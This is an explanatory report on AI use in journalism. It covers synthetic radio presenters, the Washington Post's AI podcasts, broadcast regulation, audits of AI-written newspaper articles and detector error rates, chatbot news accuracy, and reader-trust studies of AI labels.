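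The stations' owner, Southern Cross Austereo, uses AI to help gather and draft bulletins. A manager said early findings pointed to human error but didn't rule out a role for AI. A month earlier, the company had said journalists fact-check, edit and read all its bulletins, according to Seyderhelm, in *Triple M identifies fugitive as Adelaide journo in AI oopsie*. Some of its regional newsreaders were doing as many as 39 bulletins a day, according to Radio Today's *Media Watch unpicks SCA’s AI news aspirations*. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 12 minutes for each bulletin, including reading it out, though the Adelaide staff may have had longer. Anyone who opened the article would have seen Hogarth named at the top as its author, whether a person or a program confused the names.

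### What audiences knew

Broadcasters have used AI presenters since at least November 2018, when the Chinese state news agency Xinhua and the technology company Sogou unveiled two AI anchors modelled on real newsreaders. Xinhua said from the start that they were AI. The anchors could work around the clock, but they only read out text that people typed in, so the same people remained responsible for the words as before.

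OFF Radio Kraków, a Polish public station, was also open about its AI hosts. It relaunched on 22 October 2024 with three AI characters, each with a personality, interests and a generated portrait, and advertised itself as Poland's first station created almost entirely by AI, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish broadcaster shuts down AI-run radio station after a week following backlash* (2024). About a dozen journalists had lost their jobs there in August. The editor, Marcin Pulit, insisted that AI was not the reason and that the station had almost no listeners, according to ABC News' *Polish radio station replaces journalists with AI 'presenters'*.

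About 20,000 people supported a protest petition by former staff. Newsday reported that Pulit ended the experiment on 28 October, one week into a planned three months, and said it had achieved its aim of starting a debate. The station then played only music, without presenters, according to Heise's *Polish AI program for radio discontinued after just one week*.

For six months, CADA, a hip-hop and R&B station in Sydney, broadcast *Workdays with Thy*, four hours of music each weekday, without disclosing that its host was a synthetic voice made with software from the company ElevenLabs, according to The Independent's *Australian radio station secretly used an AI host for six months*. A newsletter questioned whether Thy existed, and in April 2025 the *Australian Financial Review* established that she didn't. Other outlets had tried to establish this and failed, according to The Carpet's *Radio’s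 Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed*.

A manager who looked only at the complaints in these two cases might well conclude that it is safer not to tell listeners about an AI presenter. The Kraków station told its listeners and gave up after a week, while the other kept quiet and carried on for six months. But disclosure wasn't the only difference. The Kraków station had also just parted with its journalists, and a music host has fewer facts to get wrong than a newsreader.

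On 20 October 2025, the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed *Will AI Take My Job?*, a documentary whose presenter seemed to report from several locations. In the closing moments, the presenter told viewers that AI had generated its face and voice and that it had never been on location. Channel 4 said this complied with its guidelines on telling audiences about AI. Anyone who switched off early would still have thought that a reporter had visited those places. The late disclosure suited a film about how easily AI can fool people, but that reason would not justify a late disclosure in a daily bulletin. Louisa Compton, the head of news, said Channel 4 would not be "making a habit" of AI presenters.

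### The *Washington Post*'s podcasts

In December 2025 the *Washington Post* released "Your Personal Podcast", which used AI to write and voice episodes based on the paper's journalism. Users of the paper's app could choose the topics, length and hosts. Because the software produced a separate episode for each user, no editor could listen to every version before it went out.

The *Post* knew before the launch that the scripts were poor. Tani (2025) reports in *‘Iterate through’*, an article for the news site Semafor, that staff rated each script as publishable or not in three rounds of internal tests, and between 68% and 84% failed. The internal review concluded that more small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended launching the tool, with a notice that it was a work in progress and could make errors. Within 48 hours of the launch, staff had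 found mispronounced words, misattributed and invented quotations, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own.

The *Post* told its testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, so the failure rates don't measure the share of scripts with false statements. But even in the best round, only 32% passed. If that rate held after the launch, a weekday listener had about a 1 in 300 chance of hearing five publishable episodes in a given week (0.32⁵ ≈ 0.003).

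The *Post* kept the podcasts running. A spokesperson said that digital products go through a trial stage and that the paper had clearly marked this one as a beta, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. That defence is weaker for a news podcast than for a crossword app, whose bugs affect only its users, because a podcast can harm people it misquotes, who never agreed to take part in the trial. Listeners also can't tell from a general warning which quotation is false.

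Personalised episodes also make complaints harder. A politician who hears from a constituent that the *Post* misquoted her can't look up the episode, because other users have heard different ones. The *Post* can investigate only if it has stored every script. But if it also records who played each episode, it can send a correction to exactly the people who heard the error, which no radio station can do.

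### What broadcast regulators require

Broadcasters generally need a licence and have to follow their regulator's code, whereas newspapers can decline to join a press council. In *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming*, a note of 3 April 2023, the British regulator Ofcom reminded licence holders that they remain responsible for complying with its existing Broadcasting Code when they use AI-generated voices and pictures.

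The Code requires "due accuracy" for news in any form, which the European Audiovisual Observatory explains as accuracy adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. If a synthetic newsreader named the wrong man as a fugitive, the station would have to answer for the error just as it would if a human newsreader had made it. Ofcom could fine the station or, in an extreme case, revoke its licence.

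Broadcasters don't need Ofcom's approval to use AI if they are confident they can do so responsibly, according to the strategy Ofcom (2026) published in June. Ofcom also identifies live programmes as a particular difficulty. An editor can't listen in advance to a sentence that software composes on air, as they could with a recorded bulletin.

Since 1 July 2026, Australian commercial radio stations have had to tell listeners when a synthetic voice hosts a regular programme or a news broadcast. *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026), from the regulator ACMA, calls this the first time a broadcasting code there has dealt with AI. Stations can disclose this on air, but a notice on their website or social media is enough, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh*. The rule exempts weather and traffic reports, advertisements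 and streaming. Simon Kennedy, head of a voice actors' association, called the rule "not close to good enough".

He is right about the website, because a driver who hears a bulletin won't look up the station's Facebook page to find out whether the newsreader exists, and probably can't tell by listening. Coats (2026), in *Study*, reports that in a blind study of 1,326 weekly radio listeners, AI and human voices scored almost the same until people learned which was which.

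The Australian rule also covers only the voice. A station must disclose its use of a synthetic voice even if a journalist wrote the bulletin. It doesn't have to disclose anything when a journalist reads out a bulletin written by AI, although that bulletin is more likely to contain an invented fact.

According to ACMA's *Broadcasting industry codes of practice*, a listener who suspects a breach has to complain to the station before going to the regulator, and the regulator can impose extra conditions on the station's licence. The regulator can't investigate the same programme when a station streams it. It has asked stations to apply the code to their streaming services voluntarily and warned that new regulations may follow if they don't.

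### Corrections that listeners never hear

A newspaper can put a correction on the web page where the error appeared, so that later readers see both, but radio listeners have usually stopped listening by the time an error is corrected. The Adelaide stations published corrections online within an hour, but their audience had heard the accusation on air. If each of the six bulletins had reached a random quarter of the morning's listeners, together they would have reached about 82% (1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.82), while a single correction on air would have reached 25%. To reach as many people, the stations would have had to broadcast the correction six times.

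British stations should normally correct significant news mistakes on air, quickly and at a suitable time. Australia's regulator, ACMA, sought a similar rule while the radio industry was drafting its new code. ACMA (2025) objected that a station could still correct an error on a website, or at an hour when the people who had heard it were unlikely to be listening. It asked for corrections close to the error and aimed at the same or a similar audience. The final code strengthens the rules on corrections, according to ACMA's *New commercial radio code now in effect* (2026).

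Recordings raise a further problem because people keep playing them. In a South African case that did not involve AI, a complainant asked for the archived podcast of a radio programme to carry corrective context too. The ruling did not apply the complaints body's online code, and Daily Maverick (2026) asked whether the correction and apology would stay online as long as the podcast.

Synthetic voices make such a recording easy to correct. A human presenter has to go back to the studio, but software can generate the right sentence in the same voice within seconds, and listeners are unlikely to hear the edit. This also makes it tempting to correct errors without telling anyone. A publisher that replaces a sentence should say so at the start of the recording and in the text beside it. People who have already listened won't see or hear either notice, so after a serious error the next episode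 should open with the correction.

### Whose voice it is

A cloned voice relies on the real presenter's reputation. Listeners who have trusted her for 20 years will tend to believe what they hear in her voice, even if she never saw the script. Cleveland.com similarly put Kaitlin Durbin's name on a story she hadn't written, but a voice is more persuasive than a byline because the presenter seems to be vouching for each word. The *Post*'s synthetic podcast hosts even say "um" and pause, as Tani noted, which makes them sound as though they are thinking.

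Dead people can't consent to an AI clone, so someone else has to decide for them. On the day of its relaunch, OFF Radio Kraków broadcast an AI-generated "interview" with Wisława Szymborska, a Nobel Prize-winning poet who had died in 2012. Her foundation had authorised it. MCML's *Artificial Intelligence as a Radio Host* (2024) reports that the ethicist Sven Nyholm cited this approval when he stressed the need for consent, transparency and attention to purpose. The foundation could allow the station to imitate Szymborska, but the answers were still invented. In print they would have been fabricated quotations, and someone who tuned in halfway through might have taken them for an old recording.

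Living people can refuse to be copied, although an employee may find that awkward. Startup Daily reported that Australian Radio Network, which owns CADA, based Thy on someone in its finance department. A podcaster who used an AI version of herself while she had laryngitis was in a much stronger position, because she could decide what it said.

US law gives presenters some protection. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement that used a sound-alike. The ruling concerned a famous voice and a commercial, so it may not help a local newsreader. Since January 2025, California has made some contract terms on digital replicas unenforceable. The law applies when the replica would do work the person would otherwise have done, the contract doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person.

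Besides a fee, a presenter who agrees to have her voice cloned should ask for a contract that limits the clone to particular programmes, requires a named editor to approve each script, and ends the station's right to use her voice when she leaves. If the clone gets a story wrong, the station should say in its correction that she never spoke the words, because many listeners will blame her for them.

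## What audits of published news have found

Most of the AI errors described so far became public because somebody spotted a mistake and traced it to AI. These cases can't show how common AI-written news is or how often it is wrong, because they leave out accurate AI stories and inaccurate ones whose errors nobody noticed.

Readers are also poor at recognising AI text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements and could not reliably tell news written by language models from news written by humans. Famous newspapers also get more scrutiny. A reader went through Pierre Poilievre's speeches the day after the *New York Times* misquoted him, but few people would do that for a mayor quoted in a small weekly. Someone who looked only at known incidents would therefore think that AI was mainly a problem at large newspapers.

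An audit avoids this bias by collecting stories whether or not anyone has complained about them and testing them all in the same way.

### AI text in American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit so far. It covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. The researchers ran each article through Pangram, an AI detector that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that it classed some passages as AI and others as human. The two groups total 9.1%, or about 17,000 articles.

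The researchers started with 6,175 newspaper websites and kept those with a working news feed, so the 9.1% figure covers about a quarter of the papers on their list. Two of the researchers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, and Emi is its co-founder, according to a Business Wire release. Both have a commercial interest in the detector's reputation, which makes independent tests of it more valuable.

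The rate varied widely:

| Comparison | Higher rates | Lower rates |
|---|---|---|
| Print circulation | Below 100,000: 9.3% | Above 100,000: 1.7% |
| Topic | Weather 27.7%, science and technology 16.1%, health 11.7% | Conflict and war 4.3%, crime and justice 5.2% |
| Owner | Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, both over 15% | Nash Holdings and Hearst, both under 1% |
| Language | Other than English: 31.0% | English: 8.0% |
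| State | Maryland 16.5% | New Hampshire 2.9% |

A minority of small papers use a great deal of AI, while many use little or none, which complicates the comparison with larger papers. When Russell and colleagues calculated a rate of AI use for each newspaper, the median was 2.9% for the smaller papers and 1.8% for the larger ones. One outlet in the sample, *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles by AI personas.

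Owners also use AI for different kinds of stories. Pangram flagged 81% of the weather reports from Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com. Advance labels some of these reports as automated. At Boone, Pangram flagged 68% of science and technology stories and 56% of lifestyle stories. It flagged 5.2% of crime stories, which is below average, but crime is such a large part of local news that this amounts to more than 1,000 articles in three months.

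### Opinion pages

The researchers separately tested 44,803 opinion pieces that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between August 2022 and September 2025. The flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025, 4.6% of opinion pieces were flagged, compared with 0.7% of news articles in the same three papers, so opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely to be flagged.

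Guest writers account for most of the flagged opinion pieces. Pangram flagged under 0.5% of veteran columnists' work, while politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates. About 86% of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI writing, which is consistent with guests writing a draft and having AI improve it.

A year later, Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran a month of guest columns from the same papers through Pangram. Pangram labelled 10 of the 310 columns as AI and another 40 as partly AI, or 16% in all. Albergotti was surprised that the share was so low. The earlier figure of 4.6% includes staff columnists, who seldom use AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI use has more than tripled.

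### What newspapers disclosed

Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any mention of AI. In 193 of them (96.5%), the author disclosed no use of AI.

The researchers also report that 94.0% of publishers disclosed nothing, but that figure seems to be the share without a public policy allowing AI. On the websites of the 200 newspapers, they found 12 policies that allowed some use of AI, two that banned it and none at the other 186 papers, which leaves 188 (94.0%) without a policy allowing it. A policy doesn't tell readers which stories AI wrote, and at least five of the 12 papers that allowed AI had left the sampled article unlabelled.

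Both figures count newspapers equally. A chain that puts AI notices on hundreds of weather reports adds no more to the sample than a weekly that ran one flagged story, so the share of all flagged articles without a notice could be somewhat lower than 96.5%. Some of the missing notices may also be harmless, because a mixed label can result from AI tidying a few paragraphs, which many editors would not think worth mentioning.

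Researchers followed ten reporters, nearly all of them veterans, who each had at least three articles flagged for AI use by Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged almost nothing they wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 40% of their work in 2025. For one reporter, it flagged 519 of 576 articles that year. None of the ten told readers about using AI.

### How the detector works and how often it errs

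Pangram is a classifier that its developers train on texts of known origin until it can sort new ones by patterns of wording and structure. It divides an article into segments, estimates the probability that each is AI text, and combines the results into a score and a label. It has no access to the reporter's notes, drafts or chatbot account.

Other detectors use the token probabilities from which language models build sentences. These models favour likely words, so text that a second model can predict easily is more likely to come from AI. The usual measure is perplexity:

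perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

The perplexity is 10 if the second model gives every token a probability of one in ten, and 50 if it gives every token one in fifty. A low score suggests that AI wrote the text, but a routine notice about road closures written by a person can also score low because its wording is predictable.

A detector can flag a human text, which is a false positive, or miss an AI text, which is a false negative. Pangram Labs puts its false positive rate on news at 0.001%, or one article in 100,000. Russell and colleagues found a higher rate of 0.1%, with Pangram flagging five of 5,029 opinion pieces. The pieces all appeared before December 2022, so hardly any could have been written with a chatbot.

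Independent tests have also found few false positives. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts, although with a sample of 200 human texts, its true false positive rate could still be up to about 1.5%. It ranked first among seven detectors in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a much higher false positive rate for Pangram when "mixed" counts as AI, as it does in the newspaper audit. The 0.1% false positive rate for the old opinion pieces already allows for this, because the five flags include mixed labels.

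Two good detectors can still disagree. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero, a rival to Pangram, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the first group but classed 108 of the second, about a fifth, as human. The researchers think this is because the two programs treat mixed text differently.

### What false positives do to the 9%

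Suppose newspapers publish 100,000 articles and Pangram flags 9,100. Some flags are AI articles that it caught and the rest are human articles that it flagged by mistake. If p is the true share of AI articles, s the share of them that the detector catches and f the false positive rate, then:

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of AI articles.

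| False positive rate | Human articles wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | True share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (Pangram's figure for news) | 1 | 0.01% | 10.1% |
| 0.1% (the old opinion pieces) | 90 | 1% | 10.0% |
| 1% (hypothetical) | 909 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 5% (hypothetical) | 4,759 | 52% | 4.8% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the human-written articles wrongly flagged as AI happen to equal the AI-written articles missed, so the 9.1% estimate is exactly right even though one in ten flagged articles was written by a human. An audit can therefore be accurate about newspapers as a whole and still be unfair to hundreds of individual writers. The true share would be about half of 9.1% only if the false positive rate were around 50 times what Russell and colleagues measured.

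The same false positive rate makes a larger share of flags wrong where AI text is rare. Pangram flagged 0.7% of news articles in the three national papers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one in seven of those flags would be wrong.

The 0.1% comes from carefully edited opinion pieces in national newspapers, whereas most of the flags fell on local papers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors' errors vary with the kind of site. It used pages from before 2022 to estimate false positives by language, length and type of domain, then corrected its totals. A newspaper audit could do the same with old local stories. Weather reports may be prone to false positives because they are formulaic, but they made up under 1% of the articles in the newspaper audit. Even if every weather flag were wrong, the total would fall only from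 9.1% to about 8.9%.

### Why a flag proves little about one writer

On 25 November 2026 the *New York Times* published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted results from the AI detector Pangram that classified over 70% of it as AI-written. In *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Dupré, 2026), Alpert said he had written it himself. Dupré tested more of his work, and several pieces from 2026 scored above 90%, while those from the 2010s were rated fully human. That counts against the idea that Pangram mistakes his natural style for AI, but Alpert answered that his writing had changed since then, and the scores can't establish whether he used AI.

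When readers share a Pangram flag, it is weaker evidence against the writer than a false positive rate of one in 1,000 suggests, because readers run many articles through the detector and share the results that look damning. If they test 5,000 human-written columns, they should expect about five false flags to share. Further flags on the same person's work add less evidence than they seem to, since a style that triggers one false flag will probably trigger more.

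Even a correct flag doesn't show how the writer used AI. In a test described in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of human-written research abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth, told Albergotti that his *Washington Post* column was his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. Pangram scored the column as 100% AI, the same score it gave Stanley Druckenmiller's article, which he openly wrote with AI. A score of 70% also doesn't mean that AI wrote 70% of the words. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) warns against reading such percentages as independently established proportions.

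The AI text in a news story may come from someone other than the reporter. Aerts (2026) reported in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, an article for Pangram Labs, that 48% of releases on PR Newswire in June contained AI text. If a reporter pastes two paragraphs from one of these releases into a story, the story could be labeled mixed even though the reporter never used a chatbot. Russell and colleagues also found a human-written story in the *Calexico Chronicle* with a quotation that AI had apparently written for the person quoted.

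Writers who set out to deceive can avoid most detection. In the test on abstracts, Pangram missed more than 96% of AI text after software had reworded it to sound human. A writer who lets AI fix her grammar is thus more likely to be flagged than one who generates a whole article and disguises it. Russell and colleagues say that their results are not accusations. An editor who sees a flag has good reason to ask for notes, drafts and sources, and should judge the writer on those.

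### Errors in the flagged articles

The audit's most serious finding for readers is that articles labelled AI-generated more often contained hallucinated claims, meaning claims that were false or that the source did not support. Russell and colleagues manually reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and five of the human-labelled ones.

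The *LA Sentinel* reported that 52% of adult American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure was 19%. Most quotations in a *Suncoast News* story about a Board of Commissioners meeting did not match the transcript. An article celebrating the history of the *Advocate-Messenger* said the paper printed five days a week, when it prints twice a week.

The difference is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain because only five human articles were faulty. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 3 to 20 for the ratio. The researchers didn't pair articles by newspaper or topic, so part of the gap may come from small papers with few editors, which might publish more errors whoever wrote the text. Reviewers may also search an article harder if they know the software has flagged it. The ratio covers only fully AI-generated articles, since the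 check left out mixed ones.

Even so, AI was probably not the main source of false claims in these newspapers. At these rates, 100,000 articles would include about 2,100 faulty AI-generated ones and about 4,500 faulty human-written ones, because people still wrote far more of the articles. An editor would find errors faster by checking the AI-generated articles, but would still need to check the human-written ones.

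### AI answers with no editor

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of what AI produces when no editor is involved. In late May and early June, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, requesting more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The main results come from 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions. Journalists rated these answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

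The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. The EBU said in its press release that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time, which overstates the finding, because the sourcing problems included answers that simply gave no source. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

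For newsrooms, the figures on quotations matter most. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". She had actually said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The meaning is close enough that an editor reading only the draft would have no reason to question the quotation.

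These figures measure chatbot answers, not newsroom copy. The assistants searched the web for material, whereas a rewrite desk gives its model a reporter's notes or a published story. Nobody edited the answers, and a missing link may count as a serious fault in a chatbot's answer but not in a newspaper article. There was also no comparison group. If the same journalists had rated answers by human reporters without knowing who wrote them, some would have failed too. The results are most relevant to products that publish AI text without anyone reading it first, such as the *Washington Post*'s personalised podcasts.

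These figures are also out of date. In the BBC's ratings alone, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between December 2024 and mid-2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No repeat from 2026 has come to light, and *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) still cited the October 2025 figures.

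### Other countries, and the missing count of corrections

Audits of newspapers outside the United States are scarce. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) applied a purpose-built classifier to three Turkish outlets and estimated that ChatGPT had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of their news over four years. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of human-written articles, about two in five of its flags would be wrong. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) tracked words that language models overuse and found that they have become more common in news writing, while comparable ordinary words have not. This suggests that AI has influenced news well beyond English, but it doesn't show what share of articles involved AI, and reporters may have picked up some of the words from reading AI text.

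Newspapers are not unusual in publishing AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reported signs of such text in one page in ten. Pew sampled only English-language pages and did not correct for the detector's errors, so the two figures are hard to compare with each other, let alone with the figure of 9.1% for newspaper articles a year earlier.

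No audit is known to have compared how often publishers correct AI stories and human ones. Russell and colleagues counted false claims but not corrections. CNET corrected 41 of its 77 AI explainers, but that count included no human-written articles for comparison. Counting published correction notices would miss some corrections, because the *Sacramento Bee* removed a faulty sentence from an AI rewrite without a notice. A low correction rate could mean that the stories were accurate or that nobody was correcting their errors.

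To compare AI and human stories fairly, researchers would need to choose stories on similar subjects from the same newspaper, have the facts checked independently, and save each page on the day of publication. Comparing the saved copies with the live pages a month later would reveal any silent edits. If a newspaper corrects 1% of its human stories and 2% of its AI ones, researchers would need about 2,300 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At four stories a day, *Business Insider*'s AI desk would take about 19 months to publish that many.

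## How readers respond to AI bylines and labels

Only seven of the 200 flagged articles in the audit of American newspapers mentioned AI. Readers say in polls that they want far more disclosure than this, but many also say they trust a story less once they know AI was involved.

### What people want publishers to disclose

In *What do the public think of AI-written articles*, YouGov asked 2,014 British adults on 19 and 20 February 2026 when journalists should disclose their use of AI. Disclosure was wanted by 91% if AI wrote a news article without a human editor, and by 80% if a human editor was involved. The share was 79% for AI-made graphics, 71% for summaries, 60% for story ideas and 49% for proofreading.

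An editor's involvement lowers demand for a label by only 11 points, so most British readers would probably disagree with the EU's exemption for AI text that an editor has reviewed. But saying yes to a pollster takes no effort. A newspaper that disclosed everything on YouGov's list would have to label even articles in which software had only found a punctuation error, and readers might soon stop looking at the labels.

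In the same poll, 72% said they would be less likely to read an article that AI had partly written, and 3% said more likely. Yet 59% were not confident they could spot such an article, so they could avoid one only if the publisher disclosed that AI had helped write it.

The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* covers about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. Of these, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 21% with news made mostly by AI under some human oversight. The figure rose to 43% when a journalist did most of the work with some help from AI, and to 62% when no AI was involved. The press councils and the EU rely heavily on human oversight, but comfort with mostly AI-made news under some oversight was only nine points higher than with news made entirely by AI.

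One reason may be that people doubt editors check AI output. Only 33% thought editors always or often do so before publishing. The share was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it. A note saying an editor reviewed the story will therefore mostly reassure people who already trusted the publisher. People most resist AI presenters and authors, and only 19% were comfortable with newsrooms creating them.

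The Reuters Institute's latest *Digital News Report* gives a more favourable figure, though it covers news from chatbots. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7%, and 44% of active users trust the news they get. These users chose to get news this way, while newspaper readers may come across an AI byline without wanting one.

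Many people hold publishers responsible when AI gets something wrong. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on an online survey of 2,000 people in the UK, reports that 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern AI but still hold media brands directly responsible. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, which covers chatbots that summarise a broadcaster's work without its involvement, reports that 35% of British adults instinctively agreed that the news source should be responsible for errors in AI-generated news. People would presumably blame a publisher more if its own AI desk had made the mistake.

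### From headline labels to bylines

Early experiments mostly tested labels on headlines or short items. Luca Cian co-wrote one of the first, *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (2022). In an article for UVA Darden, the business school where he teaches, he reports that the label "AI-generated" lowered trust by 7 to 14 percentage points among more than 4,000 people, whether the news was true or false. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that participants took the label to mean that AI had done everything without supervision, which likely explains the lower trust. Participants marked down labeled headlines even when people had written them.

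Later studies used whole articles and separated trust from judgements of quality. Toff and Simon showed Americans AI-generated articles. Readers trusted the articles less when they carried an AI label, but did not rate them as less accurate or fair. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024), Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues had 599 Swiss participants rate articles before telling them whether AI was involved. Participants rated the human, AI-assisted and AI-generated articles about the same. Readers who mark down AI news are therefore mostly reacting to their beliefs about AI, because they can't see a difference in the text.

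Nanz, Binder and Matthes (2025), in *AI in the Newsroom*, found that people also trusted whole outlets run by AI less than outlets staffed by trained journalists, especially for politics, and were less willing to put up with advertisements on the AI-run outlets.

The wording of a byline can change how much readers think AI contributed to a story. The University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* describes an experiment in which everyone read the same story about the safety of the sweetener aspartame under one of five bylines. These ranged from "staff writer", through mentions of an AI "tool", "assistance" or "collaboration", to "artificial intelligence". According to *Readers trust news less when AI is involved*, many people who saw only "staff writer" still assumed that AI had played a part, because the byline named nobody. Readers may therefore also suspect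 AI when a publisher uses a desk byline or replaces a person's name with "editorial team".

In *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), 415 people saw content that AI had supposedly "influenced", "assisted" or "generated". They found the "generated" version least credible and the "influenced" version most credible. The label did not change how credible they found the source, and they rated a news agency as more credible than a blog. An AI label may therefore make readers doubt a particular story without harming a well-known publisher's reputation, at least after a single exposure.

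Not every study finds that readers penalize news attributed to AI. Waddell (2026), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, notes that earlier results differ in both direction and statistical significance. He suggests, among other explanations, that some participants don't remember who supposedly wrote the story and that some topics divide people more than others. In experiments with an article on gun regulation, for instance, some readers saw less bias against their own side when they believed AI had written it.

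### One line or a paragraph

Publishers that disclose their use of AI still have to decide how much to say. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared articles with no label, a one-line label and a detailed label. The researchers took six articles from news organisations such as the BBC and CNN and had ChatGPT produce two versions of each, one with small changes and one largely rewritten.

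The one-line label on the rewritten articles read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The one-line label on the lightly changed articles described AI as adding "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed label for the rewritten articles credited AI with "drafting substantial portions of the content" and stated that human editors had reviewed the final version. It also mentioned principles of transparency and accountability and gave an address for reporting errors.

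The researchers recruited 40 people around a research campus. Each read 12 short articles, half about politics and half about lifestyle, in three sessions of four. Nobody saw a label in the first session. In the other two, one group saw one-line labels and the other saw detailed ones. The researchers had told participants to read the labels, but six admitted missing or ignoring one in at least one session, so the analysis covered the other 34.

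After each article, participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was, which gave a trust score between 3 and 15. They could also spend a token to see which news organisation and headline the article came from. At the end of each session they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| Measure | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
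| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line label did not lower trust. The detailed label lowered it only for lifestyle articles, by about three quarters of a point compared with no label. This is surprising because several earlier studies found readers more sensitive about politics.

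In the interviews, 22 participants said they had checked at least one source out of interest or curiosity, and 19 mentioned trust, which suggests that the extra source-checking was not only a sign of distrust. A label that prompts readers to look up where a story came from may help them. Subscription decisions are a better sign of lost trust, since lack of trust was the most common reason participants gave for declining to subscribe. One participant said they did not need to subscribe to an outlet "that makes most of the stuff with AI".

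The sample is too small to settle much. The published percentages imply that 16 people saw one-line labels and 18 saw detailed ones. In the clearest subscription result, 17 of 34 people would subscribe without a label, compared with 4 of 18 after reading largely AI-generated articles with detailed labels. If one more of those 18 had been willing to subscribe, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant. The unlabelled session also always came first, so boredom or familiarity with the task could account for part of any change. The comparison between the two kinds of label doesn't have this problem, but it rests on two small groups of different people.

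### The labels readers design for themselves

Twenty-two of the 34 participants preferred the detailed label, even though it was the one that had lowered trust. They liked knowing what AI had done and having somewhere to report mistakes. Eleven preferred a one-line label, and eight of those wanted a way to open further details.

In the position paper *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, Prajod (2026) draws six designs from the same 34 people's suggestions. One is an information button that opens the details, and another highlights the key steps in a longer notice. The other four show AI's share of the work as a percentage, put a policy on the outlet's site instead of on each article, award a badge for responsible use, or mark stories made without AI. Prajod thinks long notices could become like cookie banners, which people dismiss while assuming the company has been open with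 them. Nobody has yet tested whether this happens with AI labels.

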